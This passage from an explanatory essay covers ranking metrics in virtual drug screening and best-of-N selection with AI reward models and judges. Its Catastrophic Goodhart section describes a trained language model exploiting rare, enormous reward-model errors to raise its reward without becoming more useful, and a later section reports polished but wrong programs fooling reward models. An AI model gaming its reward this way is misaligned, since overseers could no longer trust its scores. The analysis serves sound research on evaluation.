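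Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009) point out in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening* that actives near the bottom of the list quickly cancel out the AUC credit for actives near the top. Take 1,000 molecules with ten actives. A model that ranks nine of them in the first nine places and the tenth last has an AUC of 0.90. A model that ranks all ten between 91st and 100th has an AUC of 0.91. A laboratory that can test 50 molecules would find nine actives with the first model and none with the second, even though the second has the higher AUC. NextMove Software's *How the AUC of a ROC curve is like the Journal Impact Factor* compares this to averaging citations, where one paper with 1,000 citations raises the mean of 100 papers with one citation each from 1 to about 11.

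In *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, Truchon and Bayly (2007) showed that AUC and the average rank are poor measures for comparing methods that are supposed to put actives first. For example, three rankings of the same 1,000 molecules, ten of them active, can score the same even though they place the actives differently. The first puts five actives at the very top and five at the very bottom, the second spreads all ten evenly down the list, and the third puts all ten in the middle. In all three, the actives' average rank is 500.5 and the AUC is 0.5, but only the first ranking is useful to a laboratory.

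### Measures of early enrichment

The simplest replacement is the enrichment factor, which is the share of actives among the molecules above a cutoff divided by the share of actives in the whole list. If a laboratory tests the top 100 of the 1,000 molecules and finds five of the ten actives, the enrichment factor is (5/100)/(10/1,000) = 5. Truchon and Bayly objected that it ignores the order of molecules on either side of the cutoff. That order doesn't matter if the laboratory tests everything above the cutoff and nothing below it, but it does matter if the number of molecules to be tested is not yet known.

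Robust initial enhancement (RIE) avoids a sharp cutoff by giving the molecule at rank k a weight of e^(−αk/N), which falls smoothly down the list. A larger α makes it fall faster. RIE is the average weight of the actives divided by the average weight of all molecules, so a random ranking scores 1 on average. Its maximum depends on the number of actives, which makes it awkward to interpret, and Truchon and Bayly therefore rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

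BEDROC = (RIE − lowest possible RIE)/(highest possible RIE − lowest possible RIE).

BEDROC stands for Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC. Its parameter α sets how strongly the score favors the top of the list. The top fraction z of places receives a share (1 − e^(−αz))/(1 − e^(−α)) of the weight. At α = 20, the usual setting, the top 8% of places get about 80% of the weight.

The concentrated ROC curve also gives more weight to the top of the list, by stretching the left end of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. It replaces each false-positive rate x with (1 − e^(−αx))/(1 − e^(−α)), and the score is the area under the new curve.

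The table shows all of these for the three rankings and a perfect one, with a cutoff at 100 molecules and α = 20.

| Position of the ten actives | AUC | Actives in the top 100 | Enrichment factor | RIE | BEDROC | Area under concentrated ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five first, five last | 0.50 | 5 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Evenly spread | 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| All in the middle | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
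| All first | 1.00 | 10 | 10.0 | 18.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Benchmarks with too few inactives also can't show whether a model is good enough to screen very large libraries. An enrichment factor can't exceed the total number of molecules divided by the number of actives, since no selection can be more than 100% active. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha note in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (2024) that DUD-E, a popular benchmark, has about 61 presumed inactives for each active, which caps the enrichment factor at about 62. Laboratories can test hundreds of thousands of random molecules by machine, while a virtual screen usually proposes hundreds, so a model needs an enrichment factor of around 1,000 to find as many actives. DUD-E can't measure enrichment that high.

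Their solution, the Bayes enrichment factor, follows from Bayes' theorem. The probability that a molecule is active given a high score, divided by the overall probability that it is active, equals the probability of a high score given that it is active, divided by the overall probability of a high score. So the enrichment factor can also be written as

share of actives that score above the cutoff / share of random molecules that score above the cutoff.

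An evaluator can estimate the two shares from separate samples. If 20 of 200 known actives and 100 of 100,000 random molecules score above the cutoff, the factor is 10%/0.1% = 100, and the evaluator doesn't have to test the random molecules to confirm that they are inactive. The known actives have to resemble those in the library, or the model may just be recognising a different kind of molecule. On DUD-E, the best model scored 21 under the old formula and 23 under the new one for the top 1% of the list, but 42 and 77 for the top 0.1%, where the cap on the old formula starts to limit the result.

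### When the measures disagree about real models

Wellnitz and colleagues tested whether the choice of measure matters in practice. They used five public datasets, each recording which of roughly 270,000 to 350,000 molecules were active in a laboratory test. For each dataset, they trained some models on all the training data and others on a balanced set, made by removing most of the inactive molecules. Balancing is standard practice because it raises balanced accuracy, the average of the share of actives and the share of inactives that a model classifies correctly. They then counted the actives among each model's top 128 molecules. Each cell of the table shows the result for balanced training, followed by the result for the full data.

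| Dataset | Actives in the top 128 | Balanced accuracy | AUC | BEDROC, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 485314 | 58 / 90 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.22 / 0.27 |
| 485341 | 6 / 12 | 0.69 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.12 / 0.07 |
| 504466 | 55 / 91 | 0.83 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.25 / 0.26 |
| 624202 | 20 / 40 | 0.80 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.20 / 0.08 |
| 651820 | 63 / 99 | 0.78 / 0.58 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.24 / 0.28 |

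The models trained on the full data found 56 to 106% more actives than the balanced models, but had lower balanced accuracy every time. A model that flags 80% of the actives and 20% of the inactives has a balanced accuracy of 0.80, but with 70 inactives for every active, as in the first dataset, only about 5% of the molecules it flags are active. At the same ratio, a model that flags 20% of the actives and 0.1% of the inactives has a balanced accuracy of only 0.60, but about three-quarters of the molecules it flags are active. *The power metric* also found that balanced accuracy changed little in simulated rankings, rising from 0.50 to 0.58 between the weakest and strongest models while the enrichment factor in the top 0.5% rose from 2.3 to 32.9.

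Selecting models by BEDROC gave the worse models in two of the five datasets, even though BEDROC is designed to reward early enrichment. This is probably because α = 20 is much too low for this task. At that setting, the top 128 places in a library of 300,000 molecules get less than 1% of the weight. To put 80% of the weight on the places that will be selected, α has to be about 1.6 divided by the fraction selected. That is 16 for a funder choosing 100 of 1,000 proposals, but almost 3,800 for a laboratory choosing 128 of 300,000 molecules.

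Wellnitz and colleagues recommend reporting precision among the top N, where N is the number of molecules the laboratory can test. This measure needs no tuning, and the laboratory can check it directly after testing, whereas an enrichment factor also requires knowing how many actives the whole library contains. Their study defined success as the number of actives in the top 128, which is reasonable for a laboratory with one plate, so it is unsurprising that this measure picked the right models.

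The best model can change with the budget, as it did for the two assistants in the funding example. Clyde, Duan and Stevens (2020), in *Regression Enrichment Surfaces*, compared four deep-learning models on about 50,000 molecules. All four were 98.8 to 98.9% accurate, but accuracy was uninformative because only 2% of the molecules were hits. Model C had the lowest squared error, and it would have been the best choice if researchers had tested only the top 0.1% of its list. If they had tested the top 10%, it would have been the only model to miss some of the best molecules. Clyde and colleagues therefore suggest plotting performance across many budgets and many thresholds for how good a molecule must be to count as a hit. The plot can show when a model finds ordinary actives but misses exceptional ones. The other measures here can't, because they count all actives equally.

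### Nicholls's defence of AUC

In 2008 Anthony Nicholls argued that AUC is a better metric than its critics say and that measures of early enrichment are noisier. In results from a well-known comparison of docking programs, AUC and BEDROC were strongly correlated (R² of 0.90 after averaging). A later review took this as evidence that AUC was sufficient, although the blog post *Do BEDROC results correlate with AUC* (2016) says Nicholls had not quite claimed this.

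Nicholls was right that scores for the top of the list are noisy. *The power metric* simulated rankings of 10,000 molecules, 100 of them active. The weakest model's enrichment factor in the top 0.5% was 2.28 ± 2.06. Those 50 places held about one active on average, compared with half of one in a random ranking, so a single test could not distinguish the model from chance. If actives thin out exponentially down the list, a model with that much early enrichment has an AUC of about 0.66, which is more than five standard errors above 0.5. AUC detects the weak model easily because it uses the positions of all 100 actives.

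Zhao and colleagues call this trade-off a seesaw effect. The more a measure emphasises the top of the list, the less power it has to detect that a model is better there. With ten actives among 1,000 molecules, random rankings average about 0.055 on BEDROC, but one in twenty scores above 0.16. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, add that researchers almost never consider this uncertainty before declaring one algorithm better than another.

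But AUC's precision helps a laboratory only if models with a higher AUC also tend to do better at the top of the list. The high R² is weak evidence for this. Some proteins are easier to screen against than others, and every method scores well on both measures on an easy protein. This produces a strong correlation even if the measures disagree about which method is best. The 2016 post compared the two orderings of methods directly, using 28 methods on 88 proteins with 50 repetitions each. The median Spearman correlation between the orderings was 0.71. If the scores are roughly normal, AUC and BEDROC disagree about which of two methods is better in about a quarter of cases. Some of that disagreement could be noise in BEDROC, so the true conflict may be smaller.

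The results of Wellnitz and colleagues give Nicholls some support. AUC never scored the worse models higher, though it tied once, and it did better than BEDROC with a badly chosen α. But its differences were at most 0.02, too small to suggest that one set of models found up to twice as many actives. A laboratory choosing between models would do best to count the hits among the top N and report the margin of error. If it has too few known actives for that count to mean much, AUC can still show whether a model has learned anything, but not whether it ranks compounds well at the top of the list.

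### Better scores or more candidates

Early enrichment depends on how closely a model's scores track the truth and on how many candidates it scores. Drug companies have greatly increased the number of candidates they can score. The number of drug-like molecules that chemists could make per year rose perhaps 800-fold over the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, proposed that a fall in predictive validity, the correlation between a decision tool's scores and the outcome that matters, partly explains this rise. A decision tool can be a laboratory test, an animal experiment, an AI model or a committee's judgement.

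In the simplest version of their model, each candidate has a score and a true quality, both normally distributed. The correlation between them, ρ, is the tool's predictive validity. The company pursues candidates whose score exceeds one threshold, and a candidate succeeds if its quality exceeds another. A company that screens more candidates can set a higher score threshold. If a candidate scores y standard deviations above the mean, its quality has an expected value of ρ × y and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

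The table applies this to the top scorer from a list, counting a candidate as a success if it is in the true top 1%. For each list length, it uses the top scorer's average score.

| Candidates screened | Average best score, in standard deviations | Chance of success, ρ = 0.5 | Chance of success, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 21% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 32% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 44% | 65% |
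| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 55% | 77% |
| 10,000,000 | 5.30 | 65% | 86% |

For a company that screens 1,000 candidates, raising the validity, ρ, from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as screening ten times as many. For a company that screens 100,000, it helps as much as screening a hundred times as many. This is because ρ multiplies the whole score, while the best score grows very slowly with the length of the list, roughly with the square root of its logarithm. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), stress that many scientists would consider a change of 0.1 trivial or impossible to measure. They estimate that if all the work before human trials is treated as one decision tool, raising its validity from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate entering trials.

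Validity also compounds over several stages. Each stage multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the share of good ones that pass, divided by the share of bad ones that pass. If a company starts with one good candidate per 1,000 bad ones and has three stages that each pass 50% of the good and 5% of the bad, it ends up with equal numbers of both, but loses seven-eighths of the good candidates. Companies usually check each stage only against the next one, so a tool can appear to work well because it predicts the next test, even if neither is a good predictor of whether a drug helps patients.

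Scannell and colleagues' clearest historical example is the search for antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins, with less success. This fits the theory, but the earlier researchers also had the easiest drugs still to find. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the validity of disease models falls over time for a related reason. Once a good model, such as those for stomach acid, has led to good drugs, researchers no longer need it, while poor models, such as some cancer cell lines, stay in use for decades because the disease remains unsolved.

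The value of an extra 0.1 of validity depends on the task. If only the true top 0.1% of candidates succeed and a company screens 1,000 of them with a validity of 0.5, its top scorer has a 4% chance of success. Raising the validity to 0.6 increases that chance to 8%, while screening ten times as many candidates instead increases it to 9%. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, modelled a single trial that 39% of candidates would pass. Raising its validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance that a passing candidate would be profitable by 18%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased that chance by only 1.5%. The second gain is smaller because such a lenient trial already passes nearly all the best candidates at a validity of 0.8.

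### What one correlation leaves out

The normal distribution has a thin tail, and the table counts every success the same, however large it is. The results are different if a candidate's value is lognormal and the scores correlate with its logarithm. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of candidates hold about 9% of the value. For a company screening 1,000 candidates, raising the validity from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected value of a candidate with the average best score by 31%, and screening ten times as many increases it by 36%. With a standard deviation of 2, the top 1% hold 37% of the value, and the gains are 53% and 84%. Screening more candidates helps more than raising the validity when the tail is heavier because a more valid score leaves less room for a candidate to turn out far better than predicted, and those surprises are worth a great deal. Scannell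 and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

The other simplification matters more for judging AI systems. The model assumes that a tool is equally informative over its whole range, so that one correlation describes it completely. Real tools may be more informative in some parts of the range than in others. Suppose a tool reports only whether a candidate is above or below average. Its correlation with a normally distributed quality is high, at 0.80, but a candidate it rates above average has just a 2% chance of being in the top 1%, however many candidates the company screens. A tool that identifies the top 1% perfectly but cannot tell the other 99% apart has a correlation of only 0.27. Predictive validity is therefore an average-case metric too, and a company that chose its tools by correlation alone could reject the best one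 available. Scannell and colleagues mention rank correlation and AUC as alternative measures of validity, but the first tool would also score higher on rank correlation, and on AUC if a hit meant any candidate above average.

Even the overall correlation is hard to measure. Candidates that a tool rejects almost never reach human trials, so nobody learns how good they were. If researchers could try a random sample, they would need roughly 750 candidates per tool to reliably distinguish a validity of 0.5 from 0.6. Scannell and colleagues argue that companies should settle for reducing their uncertainty, for instance by breaking the question of a tool's validity into parts that experts can assess separately.

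### Benchmark scores and laboratory hit rates

In virtual screening, researchers can at least compare a model's scores with laboratory results. But benchmark scores often vary widely from one reasonable benchmark to another, which makes them a less reliable guide to those results. Brocidiacono and colleagues tested a widely used docking program, AutoDock Vina, on DUD-E and on BayesBind, a benchmark they built to be more realistic. Vina's median Bayes enrichment factor, at whichever cutoff gave the highest value, was 32 on DUD-E and about 3 on BayesBind. Its best result for any protein in BayesBind was 50, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 100. They suggest that DUD-E is easier because its actives bind more tightly and its presumed inactives differ from the actives in subtle ways that a model can exploit.

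Machine-learning models can also do well on a benchmark by memorizing similar molecules from their training data. On BayesBind, a simple method that looks up the most similar training examples beat every other model, including a neural network trained on the same data. Brocidiacono and colleagues had already tried to keep similar proteins out of the test set. Even after they removed the proteins on which the lookup method did best, no model was appreciably better than it.

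Much of the recent progress is in speed. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* (2025) describes a model that predicts docking scores, so the slower docking program has to process only a small part of the library. The model cut 3.5 billion molecules to 5 million and reduced the computation required 568-fold. For one protein, about 49% of the molecules it predicted to score well did so, a 49-fold enrichment. But a docking score is itself a proxy, so the enrichment measures only how well the model predicts docking scores, and the laboratory hit rate still depends on how accurate docking is.

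Laboratory results are encouraging but hard to attribute to AI. *Ultrahigh-Throughput Virtual Screening Strategies against PPI Targets* (2025) reports screens for molecules that block two proteins, STAT3 and STAT5b. In four screens that used AI to speed up docking, between 18.8% and 50.0% of the tested molecules were active. A screen of a library that chemists had assembled from existing knowledge had a hit rate of 3.7%, and none of 15 molecules from a comparison set qualified as a hit. Hit rates in virtual screening usually range from 1 to 40%. But the AI-based screens used different libraries from the others, and the choice of library may explain much of the difference, because the hit rate against STAT3 was 18.8% with one library and 50.0% with another.

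*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (2026) offers better evidence that scores are informative near the top of the list, which a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee. The researchers docked libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules against the same protein. Hit rates rose as docking scores improved, and the larger library did better among the highest-scoring molecules, although very large docking runs can also rank false hits at the top. The larger library also produced more potent molecules, some active at nanomolar concentrations, while no hit from the smaller one had a measurable effect on the protein's function. The comparison between the libraries is uncertain because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one.

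Hit rates don't reflect such differences in potency, just as VCBench's scores don't reflect the size of a start-up's success. A molecule that works at 10 nanomolar and one that needs 100 micromolar, a concentration 10,000 times higher, can both count as hits.

None of these studies compares several AI models to check whether those with higher benchmark scores also have higher laboratory hit rates. *A Database for Large-Scale Docking and Experimental Results* (2025) provides data for a partial test. It covers 11 proteins and 6.3 billion docked molecules, 3,729 of which laboratories have tested. Researchers could score the tested molecules with several newer models and see which model ranks the most potent ones highest. But the original teams mostly tested molecules that docking had ranked highly, so the data would be of little use for judging how well a model finds active molecules that docking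 misses.

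## What happens when only the highest-scored candidates are chosen

A laboratory that can test only a few hundred of a billion molecules depends entirely on how good the top-ranked ones are. Language model developers often use a similar method called best-of-N selection. They have a model write N answers to a question, score each one with a reward model (a second model trained to predict which answers are good), and keep the answer with the highest score. A funder who gives a single award to the highest-scored of N proposals is also using best-of-N selection.

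The highest score in a set usually overstates the candidate's true value, because candidates reach the top partly through quality and partly through lucky errors. This is called the winner's curse. Suppose true values and scoring errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top scorer of 1,000 candidates then scores 4.58 above the mean on average, but half of that is error, and its true value is only 2.29 above the mean. The judge's average error over all 1,000 candidates is close to zero, so a check for overall bias would miss this overstatement.

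In this example the top scorer is still the best choice, because expected value rises steadily with the score, but the funder should expect its value to be lower than its score. With other kinds of error, the top scorer can be no better than a random pick, or worse.

### How the number of candidates changes what matters

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a short identity to work out when this happens. Let u be a candidate's score quantile, so that u = 0.99 for a candidate that outscores 99% of all the others, and let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at that quantile. A candidate at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N × u^(N−1). The expected value of the choice is therefore

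V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

When the highest-scored of N candidates is chosen, every quantile of the scores has the same weight if N = 1, but the top 1% has 47% of the weight (1 − 0.99^64) if N = 64. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that scores everything too generously by the same amount makes the same choices as one that doesn't.

Suppose a judge gives its highest scores to the 1% of candidates that are worthless and ranks the rest perfectly. The values of the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 0.99.

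| Candidates, N | Chance that the winner is from the top 1% of scores | Expected value with this judge | Expected value with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The judge is very useful with ten candidates, barely better than a random pick with 64, and much worse than a random pick with 256. Yet it orders 98% of pairs correctly and has a Spearman correlation of 0.94, the same figures as the judge in the funding example that ranked the ten great proposals last. Only about 2% of random pairs include a candidate from the top 1% of scores, so a fault confined to those candidates can't change pairwise agreement by more than about 2 percentage points.

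In general, a fault in the top fraction δ of scores has little effect when N is far below 1/δ, but determines the outcome when N is far above 1/δ. Choosing many candidates at once reduces the damage. For example, a funder who used this judge to pick 100 of 1,000 proposals would waste about ten of the 100 grants.

An additional candidate changes the choice only if it outscores the current best. More candidates can therefore lower the expected value only if Q falls somewhere in the score range, and for large N it must fall near the top. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, an evaluator can stop at the first N where another candidate no longer helps, because adding more won't help later either.

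### When true value has an upper limit

Whether Q falls near the top depends on how the judge's errors are distributed. Suppose one candidate in ten is good and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the score is the value plus a random error. A candidate that scores 5 is either a good one with an error of 4 or a poor one with an error of 5. The rarer an error of 5 is compared with an error of 4, the more likely it is that the candidate is good.

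The table gives the chance that a candidate with a given score is good. The Gaussian (normal) errors have a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace errors, whose tail falls exponentially, have a scale of 1. The heavy-tailed errors have a Pareto tail with an index of 2.

| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 47% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 23% | 13% |

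With Gaussian errors, large errors become rare so quickly that a high enough score is almost proof of quality, and best-of-N selection keeps improving as N grows, though slowly. With Laplace errors, each extra unit always makes an error 2.7 times rarer, so beyond a certain point higher scores add no information and V(N) levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9, so an extreme score is hardly any evidence of quality, and the expected value of the chosen candidate falls back toward that of a random pick.

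There is a best number of candidates, N, only in the heavy-tailed case, and it can be small. Gui and colleagues calculated it for Student's t errors, which have a bell-shaped middle and power-law tails, with half the candidates good. The best N was 5 for a tail index of 1, 11 for an index of 3, and 22 to 24 for an index of 5. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these numbers. Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors mixed with Gaussian ones eventually causes a decline, but the decline starts at a larger N when the share is smaller. Testing a limited number of candidates therefore can't prove that a larger number would be safe.

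All of this assumes that errors are equally large for good and poor candidates. If they are larger for poor ones, even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than random. Suppose good candidates score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and poor ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A random good candidate outscores a random poor one 81% of the time. But if the two groups are the same size, about 43 times as many poor candidates as good ones score above 6. A judge of research might behave like this if it gave most weak proposals low scores but a few very high ones.

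### When true value is heavy-tailed too

Assuming a limit on true value makes sense for a mathematics answer, which is right or wrong, but less sense for research. If value and scoring error both have heavy tails, an extreme score can come from either an exceptionally valuable candidate or an exceptionally large error. It rarely comes from a moderate amount of both, because when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is very large.

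The odds that an extreme score marks a real winner are therefore roughly the chance of a value that large divided by the chance of an error that large. If value has a Pareto tail with minimum m and index α, and error has one with minimum k and index β, the odds at a score of t are

(m/t)^α / (k/t)^β = (m^α / k^β) × t^(β − α).

If value has the heavier tail (α below β), the odds that a high score marks a real winner improve as the score rises, and the most extreme scores belong mostly to real winners. With α = 1.5, β = 2 and both minimums equal to 1, the odds are 10 to 1 at a score of 100 and 100 to 1 at a score of 10,000. Swapping the indices reverses the odds to 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, so the most extreme scores are mostly errors. If the indices are equal, the odds are (m/k)^α at every high score. With an index of 2 and values typically twice as large as errors, four out of five extreme scores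 mark real winners, however many candidates there are.

But choosing the top scorer can be worthwhile even when that choice is nearly always wrong. In the unfavorable case, where the index is 2 for value and 1.5 for error, about one candidate in a million scores above 10,000, and only 1% of those are real winners. But those winners are worth about 20,000 on average, so a candidate with such a score has an expected value of about 200, a hundred times the overall mean of 2. Precision at the top of the list would mislead here for the same reason that accuracy did in the funding example.

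Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, as a candidate's score rises, its expected value falls back to the ordinary average if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's. For Pareto tails, this means that the indices differ by more than 1. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and value has no upper limit, expected value grows without limit as the score rises. Both results assume that errors are independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably untrue in practice.

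Kwa and colleagues mainly studied training language models with a reward model, where developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, hoping to limit the harm from errors in the reward. They showed that the penalty may not limit this harm if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model can behave almost exactly like the original but very occasionally give an answer with an enormous reward error, which can raise its average reward by any amount without making it more useful. But the rewards they measured from two open reward models mostly looked thin-tailed, so they had no evidence that this was happening.

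Nobody has measured which tail is heavier for AI judges of research. Many of these judges score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, which would hide both tails. The identity still applies because it uses only the order of the candidates, but an evaluator would have to find out what the top-scored candidates are actually worth.

### Tests on simulated and real judges

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection with up to 512 candidates in 162 settings, which combined three distributions of true value, six correlations between score and value, and nine kinds of error. In the settings that met their theory's assumptions, the results matched its predictions. As candidates were added, expected value never fell with Gaussian errors, and it always peaked and then fell when the error had a tail index between 2.5 and 6. With an index of 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates because the decline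 would start only at a larger number.

A more accurate judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With an error tail index of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between score and value, expected value peaked at 12 candidates and then fell by 0.50 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at 32 candidates and fell by 0.30.

In 12 extra settings, the size of the Gaussian errors depended on the candidate's true value. When errors were largest for poor candidates, adding more candidates eventually lowered the expected value of the choice in four of six settings, and in the worst one it ended below that of a random pick. One of those four judges put 82.8% of pairs in the right order, yet its choices were best with 32 candidates and 0.60 standard deviations worse with 512. So a judge can have good average accuracy and still choose badly when only the highest-scored candidates are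 taken, at least in a simulation designed to allow this.

Such failures were much rarer among real reward models. Gui and colleagues used public data from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Each benchmark had about 500 questions, with 32 answers to each question. Thirteen reward models had scored the answers, which gave 65 combinations of model and benchmark. Their tail statistic was the share of correct answers among the four highest-scored minus the share among all 32. It was negative in only six combinations, all in programming. In the worst case, the highest-scored of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one picked at random.

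The wrong programs near the top tended to look polished: they were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them were valid code with documentation. The failures also depended on which model had written the programs. One reward model's top four programs were 13 points better than average when Llama 3 8B had written them and almost 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku had. A developer who tested this reward model on programs from only one of them could have been badly wrong about the other.

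All six failing reward models also did poorly on average, putting only 39% to 54% of pairs in the right order, which is about chance or worse. Gui and colleagues then checked how well each measure predicted, on new data, where a limit on N would help. The tail statistic had an AUC of 0.983 and pairwise agreement had 0.972. That difference is well within the margin of error, because a limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests.

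This limits the case against averages. Rejecting reward models with low pairwise agreement would have avoided all six failures without any measure of the tail. The tail statistic adds information about which values of N are risky. Limiting N on that basis raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 points across the six failing combinations.

The top four of 32 is the top 12.5%, though, which is far from the top 1%. A second experiment tested more selective choices, using 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics problems and four reward models, each shown the answers with and without the questions. Only one of the 16 combinations had a statistically clear decline, and it too had a poor average, with a reward model that saw only the answers and put 58% of pairs in the right order. Neither experiment tested heavy-tailed value, because every correct answer counted the same, and the reward models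 were small or old by current standards. The experiments are evidence that good averages usually go with good choices among a few hundred answers that are right or wrong, but much weaker evidence about choosing among thousands of research proposals, where a few are worth far more than the rest.

### Picking the best research run

Research is also harder to judge than a mathematics answer. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as judges of AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports. They copied records of the agents' work and final reports, and added one realistic flaw to each copy, such as an invented citation or a search that ignored part of the question. A judge was right if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy. The best judges did this for 46% of flaws in reasoning, 55% of flaws in tool use and 48% of flaws in final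 reports. Ties counted as failures, so these figures aren't directly comparable with a coin toss.

Wang and colleagues then gave the judges the original together with four to seven flawed versions, and counted a success only if the original scored highest. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs. The drop was largest for records of the research process, which are long, and smaller for final reports.

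Some of that drop comes simply from adding rivals. If the comparisons were independent, a judge that prefers the original in 80% of pairs would prefer it to all of four rivals 41% of the time and to all of seven rivals 21% of the time. Real comparisons aren't independent, because the original has the same score in each, so adding rivals should cause a smaller drop than this. The result still shows that accuracy on pairs overstates how often a judge will find the one sound candidate in a set, but the effect of adding rivals keeps it from being clear evidence that judges get worse near the top of their range. The result also doesn't measure how much value is lost, because choosing a report with one awkward paragraph counted as the same error as choosing one with fabricated findings.

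The judges did better when they looked at one part at a time. GPT-5.4 caught 37% of the flaws in reasoning when it scored the whole record, and 56% when it scored only the step that differed. Having the AI check every step would be too expensive for every candidate, but an organisation could do it for a few finalists. Each check would take longer than in the experiment, where the judge was given the suspicious step.

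### Artefacts in large docking screens

Drug screening gives the clearest real example of a fault that appears only among the top-scored candidates, because chemists have used the same scoring methods on larger and larger libraries. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) found that the best docking scores improved as libraries grew, but suspiciously fast at the very top. Many of the molecules there didn't fit the protein especially well. They were artefacts, molecules that score highly only because of a flaw in the scoring method. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 were modelled with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place.

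These artefacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000, so they were largely confined to the top 0.008% of the list. An average over the whole library would not have revealed them. Lyu and colleagues add that artefacts are too rare to appear in the tests chemists usually run before a large screen, and that each protein tends to have its own kind, so fixing one kind doesn't prevent others.

They explain the growth by supposing that one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact that outscores every genuine candidate. A library of a million molecules then contains ten artefacts, which take ten of the top 100 places. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which take all 100. The scoring method is equally accurate in both cases. The same could happen to a research organisation that tests an AI judge on a few hundred proposals written by people and then uses it to pick the best of a million ideas generated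 by another AI.

Larger libraries have nevertheless produced better results in the laboratory. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared screens of 99 million and 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme, AmpC β-lactamase. The hit rate was twice as high in the larger screen, and it rose steadily with the docking score. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers had tested only 44 molecules from the smaller library, and they found that hit rates stabilize only after several hundred tests.

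Human judgement may also have helped. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, the chemists in the larger screen tested only negatively charged molecules, because most known inhibitors of the enzyme are negatively charged. Over 96% of the 727 molecules in the top-scoring group were negatively charged, and most of the others were artefacts. The rule therefore removed some artefacts before testing, though some of the negatively charged molecules may have been artefacts too. A larger pool can apparently still help when some artefacts reach the top, at least if someone filters some of them out.

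Choosing candidates from a wider range of high scores can reduce the damage, even without knowing what the artefacts look like. Lyu and colleagues simulated picking 20 molecules from each of five ranges, from the top 100 down to the top million. In large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts among the 100 chosen molecules from 100% to between 25 and 50%. They argue that this loses little, because the top million of a billion molecules may have nearly the same chance of working. The AmpC results cast some doubt on that, since hit rates there kept rising with the score.

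Another way is to rescore the top candidates with a different method that is unlikely to have the same flaws. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports a test of this on AmpC. The second method flagged 39 of 128 high-ranking molecules as probable artefacts, and none of the 39 worked in the laboratory. If one in ten of them had been active, the chance of 39 failures would have been under 2%. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) compares this to the usual advice to confirm laboratory hits with several physical methods. For an AI judge of research, the equivalent would be a second judge that makes different mistakes. A second language model trained on similar data might overrate the same polished but worthless proposals.

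## Regret as a measure of what a wrong choice costs

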